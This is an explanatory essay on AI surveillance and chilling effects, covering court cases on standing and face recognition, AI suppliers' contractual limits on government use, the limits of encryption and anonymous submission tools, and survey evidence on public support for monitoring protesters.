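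Exceptions like the EU's preserve some of these benefits, but they leave the cameras and software in place. A protester walking past a camera cannot tell whether it is being used for a judge-approved search for a kidnapped child or by an officer who is breaking the rules. A complete ban on government use, which EFF supports, would be easier to check because any contract for the technology would violate it, but it would also prevent police from using face recognition to find the child.

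### Proving an injury in an American court

People who think surveillance is illegal can sue, but a US federal court will hear the case only if they have standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could repair. This is hard to show when the surveillance is secret and the injury is that they said less.

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), opponents of an Army programme that gathered information on civilian political activity argued that its existence discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court rejected the case by five votes to four, holding that feeling discouraged was not enough to sue without a specific present harm or a threat of a specific future one.

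*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the failed challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance, made such claims harder to bring. The court broke the plaintiffs' fear for their calls with foreign contacts down into five steps:

1. The government would target the plaintiffs' contacts.
2. It would do so under the law they were challenging.
3. A special court would approve.
4. The interception would succeed.
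5. It would pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations.

If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance of all five happening would be about 33 percent, far short of the "certainly impending" harm that the court required. The court also said the plaintiffs' spending on precautions did not give them standing, because they could not create it by harming themselves out of fear. Snowden's disclosures began less than four months after the ruling.

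In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), a unanimous Supreme Court was more receptive to a claim based on fear. New Jersey's attorney general had ordered an anti-abortion charity to hand over donors' names, phone numbers, addresses and employers. Some donors said anonymously that they would have been less likely to give if they had known this could happen. The court ruled that the demand injured the charity even before any judge enforced it. A promise to keep the names confidential would not remove the injury, because donors also feared disclosure to the officials making the demand.

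The unions suing over social media surveillance soon cited the decision to support their own standing, Law360 reported in May 2026. Government lawyers Clayton and Jude (2026), in *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, answered that New Jersey had targeted a specific charity, whereas the unions had not identified any member the programme had targeted. They compared the unions' case to *Laird*. A union member had made one social media account private and deleted another instead of making them public. The lawyers argued that this member therefore could not challenge the rules on disclosing accounts, which would mean that going silent early weakens a person's case.

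Judge Hellerstein let the unions' lawsuit continue in October, but he relied on well-publicised threats and arrests. *First Choice* likewise helps people who know that the government has demanded information about them. People whose posts are secretly read by software receive no such demand, so they are still much closer to the plaintiffs in *Clapper*.

*First Choice* also concerned a demand from a government, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether critics can challenge demands from private parties on the same grounds. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, in its litigation with Elon Musk. The head of one of them, the Midas Project, said the company wanted records of its contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former employees. A company has a legitimate interest in finding out whether an opponent in court is funding its critics, but sources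 might react to such a demand much as the charity's donors reacted to New Jersey's.

Plaintiffs who establish standing can still lose. In *Memorandum Opinion* (2023), a federal judge dismissed two documentary film organisations' challenge to a rule requiring visa applicants to disclose their social media accounts, citing the broad discretion that Congress and the president have over immigration.

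A court victory may also come too late to prevent the surveillance. Trujillo (2026) reports in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* that in October a court found the government's personnel office had broken the law by giving DOGE millions of federal employees' records. The court had not yet chosen a remedy. It can order DOGE to delete the records, but employees who worry about retaliation would have to trust that no copies remain.

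### How Europe's human rights court treated missing proof

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a similar lack of evidence in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. Police found pictures of the protest on Telegram, a messaging service, and identified him within two days, although the pictures did not name him. They arrested him in the metro a week after the protest. A court fined him about 283 euros for failing to notify the authorities about the cardboard figure.

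Glukhin could not prove that police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The European court accepted that they had, noting that the identification had been very fast, that the government had offered no other explanation and that Russian police had used the technology against other protesters. The court refused to let Russia benefit from its failure to keep records, whereas secrecy had weakened the plaintiffs' case in *Clapper*.

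The court found violations of privacy and free expression. It said that using face recognition against peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect, although it did not measure one. It also said that live face recognition needs the strongest justification, and that the law must set detailed rules for the technology. Cocito (2024) points out in *Glukhin v. Russia* that the court did not rule out face recognition altogether. A government could therefore keep its cameras and comply by writing better rules.

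In an earlier British case with a similar outcome, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used face recognition unlawfully, as Matulionyte and Zalnieriute recount. The force later wrote new rules and resumed live scanning.

The judgment had little power over Russia. The Council of Europe, which oversees the court's judgments, had expelled Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. By then Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras, up from about 175,000 in 2020, when all of them already had live face recognition. The judgment matters more in countries that still obey the court, where protesters can cite it against police who keep no records.

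### What suppliers refuse and what they promise

AI companies can limit surveillance by refusing to let customers use their products for it, but refusing can hurt their business, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on a court opinion. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" terms to AI contracts. Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and refused the new terms on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

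Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal grounds. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That decision allows the Pentagon to exclude Claude, and other suppliers have reason to expect similar treatment if they insist on such limits.

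The Pentagon has a reasonable argument against letting suppliers set these limits. Unlike a company's executives, an elected government answers to voters for how it uses military software, and a commander cannot easily plan operations that depend on a product whose maker may object. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit on surveillance when the government considers it legal to buy bulk data about Americans.

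OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February and accepted use for all lawful purposes. After criticism, it announced additional wording that said the department would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. This is stronger than a promise to obey the law because it covers data that the government believes it may legally buy. However, the word "intentionally" could allow the use of information about Americans that analysts collect while investigating foreigners.

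Outsiders cannot check whether the department follows these terms. OpenAI said its models would run in the cloud with its own safeguards and that staff with security clearances would be involved. Those employees might notice a violation, but they could go to prison for telling a reporter about classified work. An independent inspector with the same clearance could examine usage records and publish at least a count of violations. Without such an inspector, the public would probably learn of a violation only from a whistleblower.

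Microsoft enforced its terms against the Israeli military unit only after reporters exposed the surveillance, and the unit could move its data elsewhere. If an agency can choose among five suppliers, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is about 17 percent. A supplier's refusal works best when few others can offer an equally good product. Anthropic was closer to that position in classified systems in early 2026 than it is now.

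### What encryption and anonymous submission hide

Technical tools protect people without requiring them to trust the authority that might be watching. Each tool hides only certain things.

| Tool | What it hides | What it does not hide |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption, as in Signal | The content of messages, from the network and the company running the service | Messages stored on either person's phone |
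| Tor | Which sites a person visits, from the local network, and the visitor's location, from the site | The fact that someone on the network is using Tor |
| SecureDrop, a system that newsrooms use to receive documents through Tor | The source's internet address, even from the newsroom | Clues in the documents, and the employer's records of who opened them |

A person who uses one of these tools may stand out if few others do. In December 2013 a Harvard student emailed a false bomb threat through Tor to avoid an exam. Tor hid the email's origin, but the university knew who had recently used Tor on its wireless network. Few people had, and the student soon confessed. An engineer who opens SecureDrop on an office network could have the same problem.

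Workplace records can identify a source even if the submission is secure. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, mailed a classified report to The Intercept. The agency did not need AI to find that only six people had printed the report, and that one of them, Winner, had used a work computer to email The Intercept about something else.

Sources can leave out distinctive details or have software rewrite their text to disguise their style, but both make the story harder to verify. Newsrooms also have to maintain the submission system and sort genuine documents from junk. Encryption protects criminals as well as sources, and police who cannot read a suspect's messages may have to search devices or rely on informants. But weakening encryption for everyone would expose the communications of journalists, officials and AI companies to foreign spies and thieves.

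The evidence is clearer on what these tools hide than on whether they encourage people to speak. In Karpa's Kazakh experiment, a promise of encryption had no detectable effect. By contrast, more than 1,000 current and former US federal employees contacted the reporter Hannah Natanson through Signal. They had chosen to write to Natanson and could find out how the app worked, whereas the Kazakh participants had only a survey's assurance of privacy. Some of the employees might have contacted Natanson without Signal, so their number does not measure the app's effect. The comparison still suggests that people trust protection more when they can choose and check it. The FBI later seized Natanson's devices, which may have weakened that trust.

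### Public support for watching protesters

Legal limits are unlikely to last without public support. In late 2022, as part of a five-country experiment, Karpa and Michael Rochlitz asked 1,000 Americans about an imaginary government platform. It would combine face recognition, video and government databases to identify and prosecute people who broke the law. One group also read that the platform could identify people who had joined an unauthorised political protest.

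Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* reports that about 41 percent of the Americans in that group approved, the lowest share in the five countries. Approval was 33 percent among those aged 18 to 29 and 51 percent among those over 60. Karpa suggests that young people were more likely to see themselves as targets. If so, older people may have the most votes to block a ban, even though they need it least.

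The age gap is uncertain because only some participants read about protests. If one third did, and one fifth of them were under 30, the youngest group would have had about 67 people, with a margin of error of around 11 percentage points.

Liberals and conservatives differed little, at 43 and 40 percent. Karpa thinks Democrats may have been picturing the January 6 attack on the US Capitol and Republicans the Black Lives Matter protests. Both sides might support a limit if they feared becoming targets, or support surveillance if each expected the other to be the target. On a related question, about 30 percent of Democrats and of Republicans supported protesting without a permit against the other party in late 2022. By late 2025 support was above 40 percent among Democrats and below 20 percent among Republicans, so opinions about watching protesters may have diverged too.

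Karpa and Rochlitz also warn of a "ratchet effect", in which surveillance systems outlast the governments that build them and help later ones repress opponents. This is a reason to limit what governments collect, since a rule about how they use data is easier to reverse than a decision never to gather it. But limits on collection weaken security more than limits on use do, because investigators cannot go back to records that nobody kept.

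### Whether people start speaking again

No published study appears to have measured whether people protest, report wrongdoing or publish more after a limit on AI surveillance takes effect. For some limits, other events at the time would also make the effect hard to measure. Matulionyte and Zalnieriute report that Chile suspended face recognition in public spaces in early 2020, after using it against protesters. The pandemic soon kept people at home, so a count of later protests could not isolate the effect of the suspension.

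The closest case from the AI industry involves a penalty rather than surveillance. OpenAI dropped its threat to former staff's equity in May 2024, and *A Right to Warn*, a letter signed by several former employees, appeared the next month. The timing is consistent with deterrence theory, which predicts that people will speak once a threat recedes. But some signatories had already been willing to criticise the company, and public anger about the agreements alone could have prompted the letter.

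By contrast, the lasting distrust in East Germany suggests that limits on surveillance may not restore speech. It fits conformity theory somewhat better, because under that theory people can stay silent after the threat has ended.

Researchers could use the court rulings of summer 2026 to compare these predictions. The parties in the Stanford case agreed that students who had held back would resume writing if they no longer felt under threat. Researchers could count articles by noncitizens in The Stanford Daily before the arrests of March 2025, between the arrests and the August 2026 ruling, and afterwards. They could compare the paper with student papers elsewhere, which the ruling may have affected less. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research could check whether members have started signing in at events again since a judge suspended the visa policy in July.

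A slow recovery could be due to caution rather than conformity, because writers have a good reason to wait. An article published while a court order is in force stays online if a higher court overturns the order, and software can find it years later. Suppose a student thinks the government has a 30 percent chance of winning on appeal and, if it wins, a 1 percent chance of deporting the student over the article. The overall risk is 0.3 percent, which is lower than before the ruling but may still be too high for someone with a degree to finish.
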